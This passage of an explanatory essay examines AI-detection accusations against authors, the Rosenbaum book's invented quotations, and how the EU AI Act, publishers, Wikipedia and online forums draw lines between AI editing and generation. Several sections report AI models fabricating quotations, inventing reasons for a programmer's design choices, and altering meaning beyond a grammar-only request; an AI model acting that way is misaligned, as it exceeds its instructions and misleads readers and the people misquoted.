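Drafts are weaker evidence that an author worked unaided if many AI users could produce them too. Suppose that after the Pangram result a publisher thinks there is a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, that a model wrote part of a novel. Suppose also that 60% of unaided authors could produce eleven drafts and a notebook, but only 20% of authors who used a model could. Unaided authors are then three times as likely to have this evidence, so seeing it lowers the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance, which would probably not save the deal. If Friedman is right that AI users are just as likely to have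 drafts, the chance stays at 90%.

Reading the drafts could change the odds far more than counting them. Pangram marks the passages it considers AI-written, and an editor could look them up in each earlier draft. A paragraph that took shape over five versions, with false starts and changes of mind, would be much harder to explain as a model's work than one that appeared complete in the ninth. If this comparison multiplied the odds of unaided writing by thirty, odds of 9 to 1 in favor of AI use would fall to 9 to 30, a probability of about 23%. NeurIPS asked for this kind of evidence from authors who appealed, but a conference paper is short. Eleven drafts of a novel might run to a million words and would take much longer to compare, and O'Keefe wrote her letter within hours of hearing about the problem.

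Friedman also proposes a gentler first step, in which an editor tells the author that AI seems to have been involved and asks how. An author who had used a model for a few scenes might admit it more readily than if accused outright. But when the contract prohibits AI, as this agency's did, a truthful answer could end the relationship as surely as a detector's score.

### When an author blames someone else

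The dispute over Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* differs because she does not deny that AI was involved. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) reports that people online accused her of using AI to write parts of it. *The New York Times* then approached her publisher, Hachette Book Group, with what it said was evidence. In March 2026, after an investigation, Hachette cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one (Wall, *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, 2026; Illingworth).

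Ballard denies using AI herself. She says an acquaintance she hired to work on an earlier, self-published version used it without her knowledge, and she has told the *Times* she is pursuing legal action.

If her account is true, a detector could be right about the text even though she was honest about her own part in it. No test of the finished wording could show whether her account is true, because a model's sentences look the same whoever asked for them. The acquaintance's chat history, invoices, or messages about the job could help her, but someone else has some of that evidence. She could more easily prove what she sent to the acquaintance and what she got back, if she kept both files.

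Ballard put her name to the edited version, which makes her the principal in Goffman's sense, the person who answers for the text. Hachette evidently treated her that way. But her responsibility for the book does not show that she deceived anyone, because that depends on what she knew.

### Quotations that nobody said

The disputes over novels were about whether the named author had written the words, but the complaint against the American filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum was about words he had attributed to other people. His book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on what people believe, came out on 12 May 2026. Five days later *The New York Times* asked him about quotations that appeared to be false or misattributed, and the following evening he confirmed that AI had produced the errors.

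The errors were of several kinds. The technology journalist Kara Swisher did not recognise herself in a sentence attributed to her, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that a quotation attributed to her misrepresented her views on the nature of emotions. The researcher Meredith Broussard had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview rather than in the book Rosenbaum cited. Several words in a quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre were invented, but he said that it did not misrepresent him.

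A quotation can change a speaker's words but still be fair to their meaning. It can also get the words right but misattribute them. Inventing a view for someone, as happened to Barrett, does more harm than either error, because readers treat the person quoted as the principal, the one committed to what the words say.

This dispute ended within two days because the facts were easy to check. The people quoted could say whether they held the views, and their books and interviews were available for comparison, so nobody had to infer anything from style. A reader who doubts that Falade wrote a chapter has no such original to compare it with.

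Rosenbaum had disclosed in the book's acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude during research, writing and editing. He took full responsibility for the errors and said he was working with his editors to correct them. He said AI did not write the book, and when the journalist Will Oremus later suggested in *The Atlantic* that a model had written one of its sentences, Rosenbaum denied it. He later put more of the blame on the chatbots.

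Rosenbaum honestly disclosed his use of AI tools, but this did not help Barrett. He had marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker, yet invented quotations still got into print. The technology journalist Kyle Orland attributes this partly to fact-checkers' habit of assuming that writers have copied direct quotations word for word. *Wired* said it had verified every quotation in the extract it published, so such checks were possible.

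Oremus concluded that Rosenbaum's fault was using AI badly, since he had admitted using it from the start. A rule requiring only disclosure would not have caught the problem, but requiring writers to trace every quotation to its source would have, whether or not they used AI.

### Why these cases do not give an error rate

Accusations are now easy to make. An anonymous account started the case against Orélien, and Illingworth reports that since July 2026 readers of the newsletter platform Substack have been able to run Pangram on eligible posts by pressing a button. Accusations can also do serious harm. Falade lost an offer worth millions, Mertens lost her agent, and Boréal reported slower sales even while it was still supporting Orélien.

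These cases can't be used to judge whether suspicions are usually right, even if the truth about every book became known, because the press does not cover a random sample of accusations.

Suppose that publishers run a detector on 50,000 manuscripts written without AI and on others written largely by models, and that it flags 2,500 of the AI-written ones. Foster gives Pangram's own target for false positives as 1 in 10,000. If the detector met that target, it would also wrongly flag about five of the 50,000. But innocent authors have more reason to protest in public. If half of them did so, and one in 500 of the others, newspapers would report on two or three innocent writers and five who had used AI. About a third of the public cases would then be injustices, although only about one flag in 500 was wrong.

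The public cases could instead make accusations look more reliable than they are, because authors who can't afford a lawyer may give up. The figures also assume that no honest author used a model to tidy the prose, and detectors flag such text more often.

The same missing numbers make it hard to judge whether suspicion falls more heavily on some writers than others. Falade has said publicly that three Black authors won major deals in 2026 and that suspicion of AI use cancelled or disrupted all three deals. Kalache, writing about Orélien, places his case in a history of people being too quick to suspect Black intelligence of fraud. Testing whether these cases reflect a wider pattern would require knowing how many debut authors won such deals, which of them attracted suspicion, and how publishers treated white authors whose manuscripts got similar scores.

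Publishers and agents could supply some of these figures by counting the manuscripts they screen, the authors they question, and how many of them admit using AI or are later cleared. Lawsuits could reveal more about single cases, because each side would have to hand over files and explain its reasoning. Friedman notes that few lawsuits have followed, since they are slow and expensive and the accused writer would have to open their own records to an opponent's search. Even if the writer had used a model only to fix grammar, that search might turn up the kind of trace that ended Orélien's relationship with Boréal.

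## Grammar checkers, photo editing and where rules draw the line

Whether a trace of AI in a writer's files should count against them depends on what the AI did. Many people think corrections shouldn't count, because writers and photographers have long used software to correct their work without sharing the credit. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a comment on the technology forum Hacker News, notes that people already use calculators, search engines and spelling checkers before they post. It argues that a rule against AI-edited text is arbitrary when anyone may use a thesaurus, Grammarly or a friend who proofreads.

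The other half of the argument is a comparison with photo editing. A photographer who brightens a dark picture in Photoshop is still its author, and the credit line doesn't mention Adobe. By the same reasoning, Dana could have a model polish her email to Sam without owing him an explanation.

### Corrections with one right answer

The comparison works best for corrections that have only one right answer. Any competent reader would change "mabye" to "maybe", and Sam learns the same thing about Thursday from either spelling. This can be put as a condition. Write X for the text a person wrote, Y for the edited version and W for what the person means. An edit leaves the meaning alone if a reader would draw the same conclusions about W from both versions:

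P(W|Y) = P(W|X)

Suppose Dana types "mabye Thursday" and Sam thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana will come. If the software corrects this to "Maybe Thursday", his estimate stays at 50%, but if it writes "Thursday should work", his estimate might rise to 85%. Dana is no likelier to come than before, so the software caused the 35-point increase. The number of words changed doesn't matter, since "Thursday is possible but not certain" replaces nearly everything Dana typed and could still leave Sam at 50%.

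Spelling checkers sometimes fail this test too. Some early ones listed only the hyphenated "co-operation" and suggested "Cupertino", a city in California, as a correction for "cooperation". Users accepted it, and several official documents refer to the "Cupertino" of international bodies. Readers can easily spot that error. An error is harder to spot when the new sentence reads well, as when a model asked to fix only the grammar of a student's essay replaced the drawbacks of self-driving cars with their benefits. A rule-based checker could hardly have made that mistake, because the student's sentence contained no error for a rule to match.

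Defenders can rightly reply that this is a complaint about bad edits. A language model that corrected only the misspelling "mabye" would satisfy the condition as well as any spelling checker does. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on the edit, not on what the software is called.

It also settles little in practice, because users often don't know what their grammar checker runs on. Grammarly, which many people still think of as a grammar checker, offers "Fix any mistakes" alongside "Make it more detailed". The Hacker News moderator who posts as dang wrote in 2026 that he had traced many of the posts his site had classified as AI-generated back to particular users. In most of these cases, he said, the person had used a tool, such as a grammar checker, that they did not think of as AI editing, though it had left a language model's traces in the text. His experience shows that someone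 can break a rule against AI editing while believing they have followed it. It doesn't show how common this is among everyone who uses such tools, because he was describing people whose posts had already attracted attention, and he presumably relied on their own accounts.

The condition covers only what Dana means. Readers also judge what kind of person wrote a text, and spelling checkers have been changing those judgments for decades. Clean spelling was once some evidence of schooling or care. It became much weaker evidence once a machine could supply it, and few people objected. AI polishing extends this to sentence structure, tone and apparent confidence. It can make a writer seem much better educated, as it did in the British experiment on political paragraphs, while a spelling checker probably has a much smaller effect. But it is the same sort of change, and the defenders' comparison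 is most persuasive here.

### What a photographer may change

The condition works for news photographs if W stands for the scene in front of the camera. Brightening a picture adds no information about the scene beyond what the camera recorded. Cropping removes some of what the camera recorded, which can mislead, as cutting a quotation short can, but everything left in the frame was there. Adding a second plume of smoke to a picture of an air raid gives the viewer false information about the scene.

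News agencies have stricter rules. The Associated Press lets photographers crop a picture, convert it to black and white and make modest adjustments to tone and colour. It forbids them to add or remove any element, blur a background or even correct red-eye. In January 2014 it cut ties with Narciso Contreras, a freelance photographer who had shared in a Pulitzer Prize for its pictures of the Syrian war, because he had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a photograph of a Syrian fighter. Viewers learned almost nothing about the fighter from the camera. The agency checked nearly 500 of his other pictures and found no further alterations, but it did not take him back.

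The penalty looks harsh if the rule is meant to prevent false beliefs about the war, but a strict rule is much easier to apply. An editor who forbids all removals only has to compare the published picture with the original file, without arguing over which objects matter in each picture.

Cameras, like grammar checkers, have begun to use AI to change what users produce. In March 2023 a Reddit user blurred an image of the Moon, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed it with a Samsung phone. The photo showed crisp detail that the blurred image did not contain. Samsung explained that its software recognises the Moon and uses AI to enhance it. The user had pressed the shutter button without asking for any editing.

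Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a similar difficulty. In May 2024 it began labeling pictures "Made with AI", partly based on metadata that editing software had saved in the files. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of a 1984 basketball game and suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool was responsible. In July Meta renamed the label "AI info", and in September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that people had only edited with AI.

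The metadata may have accurately recorded that a photographer had used a certain tool, but it was a mistake to turn that record into a statement about how the picture was made. "AI info" avoids the false statement because it is too vague to tell users much. A writing assistant that added "written with AI" to every email it was used on would repeat the first mistake, and Sam would learn as little from a vaguer notice as Instagram's users did from "AI info".

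### A scene and a mind

A news photograph is evidence about a scene, whereas a personal text is evidence about what its writer thinks, which is harder to check. A photographer who has kept the camera's file can show what it recorded, and other people may have photographed the same event. Dana's first note is the closest thing to an original of her email, but it is itself an attempt to say what she meant. She may also change her mind while she edits. Brightening a picture doesn't alter the scene, but a writer who reads "Thursday should work" may come to agree.

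Under- or overexposure in a photo is mostly an accident of the equipment, so correcting it usually brings the picture closer to what a person standing there would have seen. Hesitant phrasing in a message, by contrast, may come from hurried typing or may be the most informative part of the message, and software can't tell which from the text alone.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) has his own rule based on this. He lets a language model proofread his blog and update his code documentation, but he himself writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I". He also removes sentences in which a model explains his design choices, because the model has made up the reasons. His rule depends on the kind of sentence, so it is easier to follow than one that separates light from heavy editing. Proofreading can still change an opinion, so he has to read the corrections.

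Some photographs and texts aren't evidence. Nobody expects a shampoo advertisement to document real hair, and people read a boiler's instruction manual to learn how the boiler works, not how the writer feels, so polishing the manual is like retouching the advertisement. Polishing a witness statement is more like retouching a news photograph, but nobody has an original to compare the statement with.

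### European law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act distinguishes editing from generating. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output as artificial in a form that software can read. The duty does not apply where the system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

The AI Act's marking duty now covers both old and new systems. Systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while older ones had until 2 December (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The amending law that created this grace period took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

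The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, set out which AI output the Commission thinks must be marked. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Grammar correction, spellchecking, minor polishing and translation need no mark. Summaries need one, as does rewriting that changes a text's "style, structure and meaning". For pictures, minor cropping and colour correction are exempt, but adding, removing or replacing objects needs a mark if it changes what the picture conveys.

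The guidelines' text examples leave unclear whether a change of style alone goes beyond standard editing. One passage says that editing does so if it materially affects "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style would be enough. But the example of rewriting joins style, structure and meaning with "and", as though all three had to change. Much everyday polishing would count under the first reading but not the second. The rewritten stories in van Nuenen's study, which changed far more in style than in content, would need a mark under the first reading but perhaps not under the second.

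According to the law firm Covington, an earlier Commission draft would have required marks on AI translations and on black-and-white pictures coloured by AI. The final version exempts both. The Commission treats red-eye correction as standard editing, but the AP bans it, which also suggests that even for photographs the boundary depends on what people use the picture for.

Providers are at least well placed to apply the test, because they hold both the user's text and the edited version. The European Commission says that where one system can do both light editing and generation, the duty to mark doesn't cover the light edits, so a chatbot company would have to sort its outputs one by one. An automatic comparison could easily tell a corrected comma from a new essay, but it would struggle with a small edit that changes the meaning, such as "often" to "always". A company could avoid the sorting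 by marking everything, since the exemption doesn't forbid marking. People who only used the grammar button would then have their writing marked as AI output, much as Meta's photographers had their lightly edited photos labelled.

The guidelines separately exempt communication aids for people with disabilities when the aids "only" transform a person's authentic input, on the ground that this does not alter its meaning. This reasoning fits a device that reads typed words aloud in a synthetic voice. It fits less well when a model expands three selected words into a paragraph by drawing on the user's old messages, which may be the most useful thing a communication aid can do.

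Article 50 has a separate rule for publishers. Organisations and professionals who use AI to produce or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Dana's email is outside this duty because she isn't informing the public of anything. Publishers are exempt if a person has reviewed the text, or it has been under editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-drafted report without a label if an editor has reviewed it and the paper takes editorial responsibility for it.

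The exception for publishers therefore in effect requires a principal, in Goffman's sense, but does not depend on who the author is or how much of the text a model wrote. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June to help companies comply. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories promise to have a policy for human review and a person or organisation that takes editorial responsibility, and media companies may rely on their existing procedures.

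Readers can easily check whether a publisher names someone responsible, but it is harder to tell whether the review was any good, since even a fact-checked book, such as Steven Rosenbaum's, can contain invented quotations. California's law on police reports requires more than a signature.

### Copyright and publishing

The US Copyright Office considered the narrower question of which parts of a work the law protects. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that an author who uses AI as an aid keeps copyright protection for what they wrote, but that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. Its example was a long prompt for a picture of a cat in spectacles, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The software followed some of the instructions but not others. It also determined the cat's breed and pose, which the prompt had left open, and drew a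 human hand holding the paper.

Some people told the Office that a user becomes the author by accepting an output as their own. The Office rejected this "authorship by adoption", even for a user who writes many prompts and picks the best result. Mastykarz takes the opposite view, that a text is yours if it expresses what you think, but the two positions are compatible because copyright protects wording and Mastykarz is concerned with thought. Dana could therefore mean every sentence of an email and own the copyright in few of them.

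The Office's rule does little to help readers. It protects the human parts of a mixed work, but someone has to identify those parts case by case from what the applicant discloses. If Dana wrote a paragraph and a model replaced most of its words, the registration might cover only the phrases of hers that are still recognisable. This will rarely matter for emails, but publishers pay for exclusive rights and have good reason to want an answer.

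Publishers' definitions allow more polishing. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, lets authors leave "AI assisted copy editing" undeclared. This covers improvements to readability, style and tone as well as grammar and spelling, and can involve rewording, provided that the AI does not create content and the authors confirm that the result reflects their original work. Some of these changes to style would go beyond standard editing under the first of the two readings of the EU's guidelines.

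Amazon's self-publishing service requires authors to declare AI-generated books but not AI-assisted ones. A book is AI-assisted if the author wrote the text and used AI to refine or check it. It is AI-generated if AI produced the text, even if the author revised it heavily afterwards. AI translations also count as generated.

Amazon's test depends on who wrote the first draft, so it is clear to writers, who normally remember. But who wrote first can be a poor guide to how much of the book is the writer's. An author who spends a year rebuilding a generated draft must declare it, while one who writes a weak draft in a weekend and has a model replace every sentence apparently doesn't have to. Amazon also can't tell from the manuscript who wrote first, because a detector may give both books the same middling score.

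### Wikipedia

Under a November 2025 guideline from the English Wikipedia's volunteer editors, people should not use language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded this guideline as a placeholder, and that more than 40 took part in the discussion that led to a stricter rule. They adopted the stricter rule on 20 March 2026, after a growing number of complaints about AI text had overwhelmed the editors who deal with them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

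Wikipedia's new rule forbids using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from other languages' Wikipedias, and they may have one suggest basic copyedits to their own writing. They may adopt suggestions after checking them, if the model adds no content of its own. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the accompanying warning that models can go beyond a request and "change the meaning of the text" so that the cited sources no longer support it.

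This wording restores the step that a chatbot removes, in which the editor decides which suggestions to accept. People already work this way with an ordinary grammar checker. An editor who pastes in a rewritten paragraph skips that step, even if the resulting sentence is the same.

Wikipedia also has an advantage that Sam lacks. Its articles are not evidence of what their writers think, and a reader who suspects that a qualifier is missing can check the source. Editors can therefore delete an unsupported claim without finding out who or what wrote it. The rule still matters because a model can produce unsupported claims faster than volunteers can check them. Wikipedia also cautions editors against deciding from style alone that someone used AI, according to Business Today's *Wikipedia bans AI-written content, tightens rules on LLM use* (2026).

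### Hacker News

Hacker News treats AI-generated and AI-edited comments the same way. In March 2026 it added the sentence "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments" to its guidelines, explaining that the site is for conversation between humans. A thread about the change by the user usefulposter, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, drew 1,582 comments in about a day.

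Generated comments had never been allowed, as dang had written the year before, when he was still reluctant to put this in the guidelines. The new part was "AI-edited", which he said was meant to protect people who run a comment through ChatGPT to fix their grammar without realising how badly other users will receive the result. He had seen many of them insulted for it. He also said that the moderators deliberately keep such rules imprecise and apply them by judgement.

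One user asked whether getting synonyms for a word from an AI would count. Another said he used a model mainly to catch mistakes, typed every comment himself and never pasted in a model's text. He added that nobody notices uses like his, so the comments that moderators recognise as AI-edited may be a small, unrepresentative minority.

That argument is sound, and invented numbers show how strong it can be. Suppose 1,000 people each edit a comment with AI, 900 lightly and 100 heavily, and readers notice 2% of the light edits and 60% of the heavy ones. They will notice 18 light edits and 60 heavy ones, so more than three-quarters of the AI editing they notice is heavy, though only a tenth of all the AI editing is. With the same numbers, though, the ban looks less oppressive, since 882 of the 900 light users would never hear from a moderator. They would still be breaking a rule, which bothers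 scrupulous people more than others.

The defenders' list implies that a forum can forbid help from a model and still permit it from a friend. One difference is that a friend can ask what you meant. Another is that different people's friends write in different styles, so their help doesn't make the whole site sound alike. Help from a model also makes mistakes harder for readers to interpret. In a July 2026 discussion that dang had joined, a commenter who reviews technical documents at work said that AI-written ones are almost impossible to give feedback on. A gap in the argument may mean that the author doesn't understand the subject, or that the author does but didn't proofread. Another commenter replied that readers can put their questions to an AI instead. The AI might explain the document, but its answers can't show what the author knows.

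### LessWrong

*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (March 2026) sets out the most detailed of these rules. LessWrong is a forum for long essays, many of them about reasoning and AI. Its moderators require authors to put "LLM output" (text from a large language model) in a marked block that names the model. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then revised it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Light editing by a model is exempt, and so are facts and arguments that authors found with a model's help and then wrote up themselves.

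The moderators' reason for the rule is that they treat writing as the author's testimony. If a reader asks an author why they are so confident of a claim, the moderators don't want the author to reply that they didn't write the sentence and, on reflection, aren't confident at all. They also think that AI editing often changes meaning in ways the author neither intended nor noticed, which fits what researchers found when models rewrote human texts.

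A footnote on where light editing ends says "We'll know it when we see it". One moderator drew the line between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. The AI researcher Neel Nanda then described a harder case, in which he dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He worried that he would have to label several of his popular posts. The moderators told him the posts were fine, partly because their detector had scored them all zero.

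This was probably the right result, but it weakens the stated rule. Nanda's posts passed because they did not read like AI text, but the policy was meant to protect testimony, which depends on what the author believes. Text from a model that imitated its user well enough could state beliefs the user doesn't hold and still pass.

Nanda suggested replacing the rule with a promise that the author stands by the content as if they had written it. Moderators answered that they didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and that even experienced users got it wrong too often. An example from the same discussion supports them. A user who was two-thirds of the way through a series of essays that he dictated and Claude tidied said he had noticed no harm. He later said that the texts were useless to anyone but himself and that he had replaced almost every sentence. He blamed his dictation more than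 the model. Still, he had approved the texts when he already knew what he meant, as every writer does when checking a polished draft.

### The EA Forum

In May 2026 the moderators of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, began requiring authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. By July they had dropped the rule. Tremlett and Francis (2026) write in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, were adding needless disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. The experiments on disclosure would lead one to expect this, since honest disclosure reduces trust and a false claim is hard to disprove.

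Since 3 July the forum has run every new post through the detector Pangram and labelled it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or left it unlabelled. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text will go unlabelled, and authors can ask them to review a label they disagree with. They call Pangram remarkably accurate, based on their own impression from using it to settle earlier cases.

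Authors can also see the label while a post is still a draft. This is fair to honest writers, who would otherwise be surprised by it in public. But it also lets anyone reword a generated post until the label disappears, without adding any ideas.

A label of this kind describes only the wording. Brad West, replying to Tremlett and Francis, objected that someone can copy an AI's faulty reasoning in their own words and get no label, while someone who checks every claim and repeatedly reworks the phrasing with a model gets one. Nick Laing answered that readers can detect bad reasoning themselves but can't tell whose words they are reading, and he wants to know that he is talking to a person. Their disagreement is more about what a forum is for than about AI. West's objection would be decisive on Wikipedia, where only the content matters, and weakest for a letter of condolence.

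### Writers who need the help

Rules against AI editing fall most heavily on people writing in a second language. *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, written about an earlier version of LessWrong's policy, complains that the rule-makers imagined a native speaker who takes ideas from a model and rephrases them. The author instead drafts their own ideas and uses the model to make the language clear.

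On Hacker News, dang has said that he would rather read second-language writers' own English, "not passed through a mechanical filter", and that mistakes are becoming a sign of authenticity. The advice is kind, but it may not be safe to follow elsewhere, because readers who don't suspect AI tend to think better of people whose writing AI has polished. Second-language writers can therefore lose standing whether their English is clumsy or smooth, depending on where they write.

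Critics of this help answer that people learned English by making mistakes long before chatbots existed. The moderator dang replied with a case from July 2026. A programmer with limited English had got a large AI model running on a slow computer, and his post about it became the most popular on the site. dang thought the post would probably have failed if he and his colleagues hadn't helped the man present it. This is a good argument against demanding fluent English, but dang also concedes by it that some writers need an editor, and few forums have moderators with time to edit posts.

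Time is a barrier for native speakers too. In *midtermist12's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, midtermist12 complained that readers who suspect AI help demand more rigour than they do of similar posts written without it. With a full-time job, midtermist12 would have posted nothing without AI. Readers who have wasted an hour on generated text have some reason to be suspicious, but their suspicion harms people who had something to say.

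Rules on translation vary widely. The EU exempts it, Wikipedia permits it and Amazon counts it as generation. A later version of *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* advises authors who aren't fluent in English to write in their own language and ask for a direct word-for-word translation, which usually reads acceptably and doesn't set off the site's detectors. However, dang calls the belief that machine translation differs from AI editing "completely wrong", at least in its effect on a text. The two forums may be seeing different kinds of translation. LessWrong's advice expressly rules out rewriting and embellishment, but a user who just asks a chatbot for English may well get them.

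### Can anyone apply the tests?

The table compares the rules for three uses of AI, and what each set of rule-makers has to go on.

| Rule | Correcting grammar | Rewriting the author's own text | Translating it | How anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to mark output | No mark needed | Mark needed if the change is substantial | No mark needed | The provider compares input and output |
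| Amazon self-publishing | No declaration | No declaration | Declaration | The author's word |
| English Wikipedia | Allowed as reviewed suggestions | Forbidden | Allowed from other Wikipedias | Cited sources and other editors |
| Hacker News comments | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not mentioned | Imperfect detection and moderators' judgement |
| LessWrong posts | Allowed | Marked block if substantial | Allowed if word for word | Detector, then moderators |
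| EA Forum posts | Label depends on score | Label depends on score | Label depends on score | Detector, then moderators on request |

The distinctions that matter most to readers are the hardest to check. Only someone who has both versions, ideally the writer, can judge whether an edit changed the meaning. A forum has only the posted version and a detector, which may flag even light polishing. The forum can enforce a rule about how a text sounds and hope that the sound roughly reflects how the author produced it.

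A rule can be vague and still useful. Nobody can say how many words a friend may suggest before becoming a co-author, and people manage without a fixed limit. But a vague rule works best where a moderator can ask the writer what happened and little depends on the answer. It works badly where software rejects text automatically, as LessWrong's does above a certain score, or where a contract worth millions depends on the result.

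Writers' own habits can help them more than rules can. Someone who asks a model to list the errors in a draft and then corrects them by hand sees each change separately and keeps the original. Tremlett and Francis recommend nearly the same practice to second-language writers on the EA Forum. It also satisfies Wikipedia's rule and falls well within the publishers' definitions. On Hacker News it arguably still counts as AI editing, though a moderator couldn't tell.
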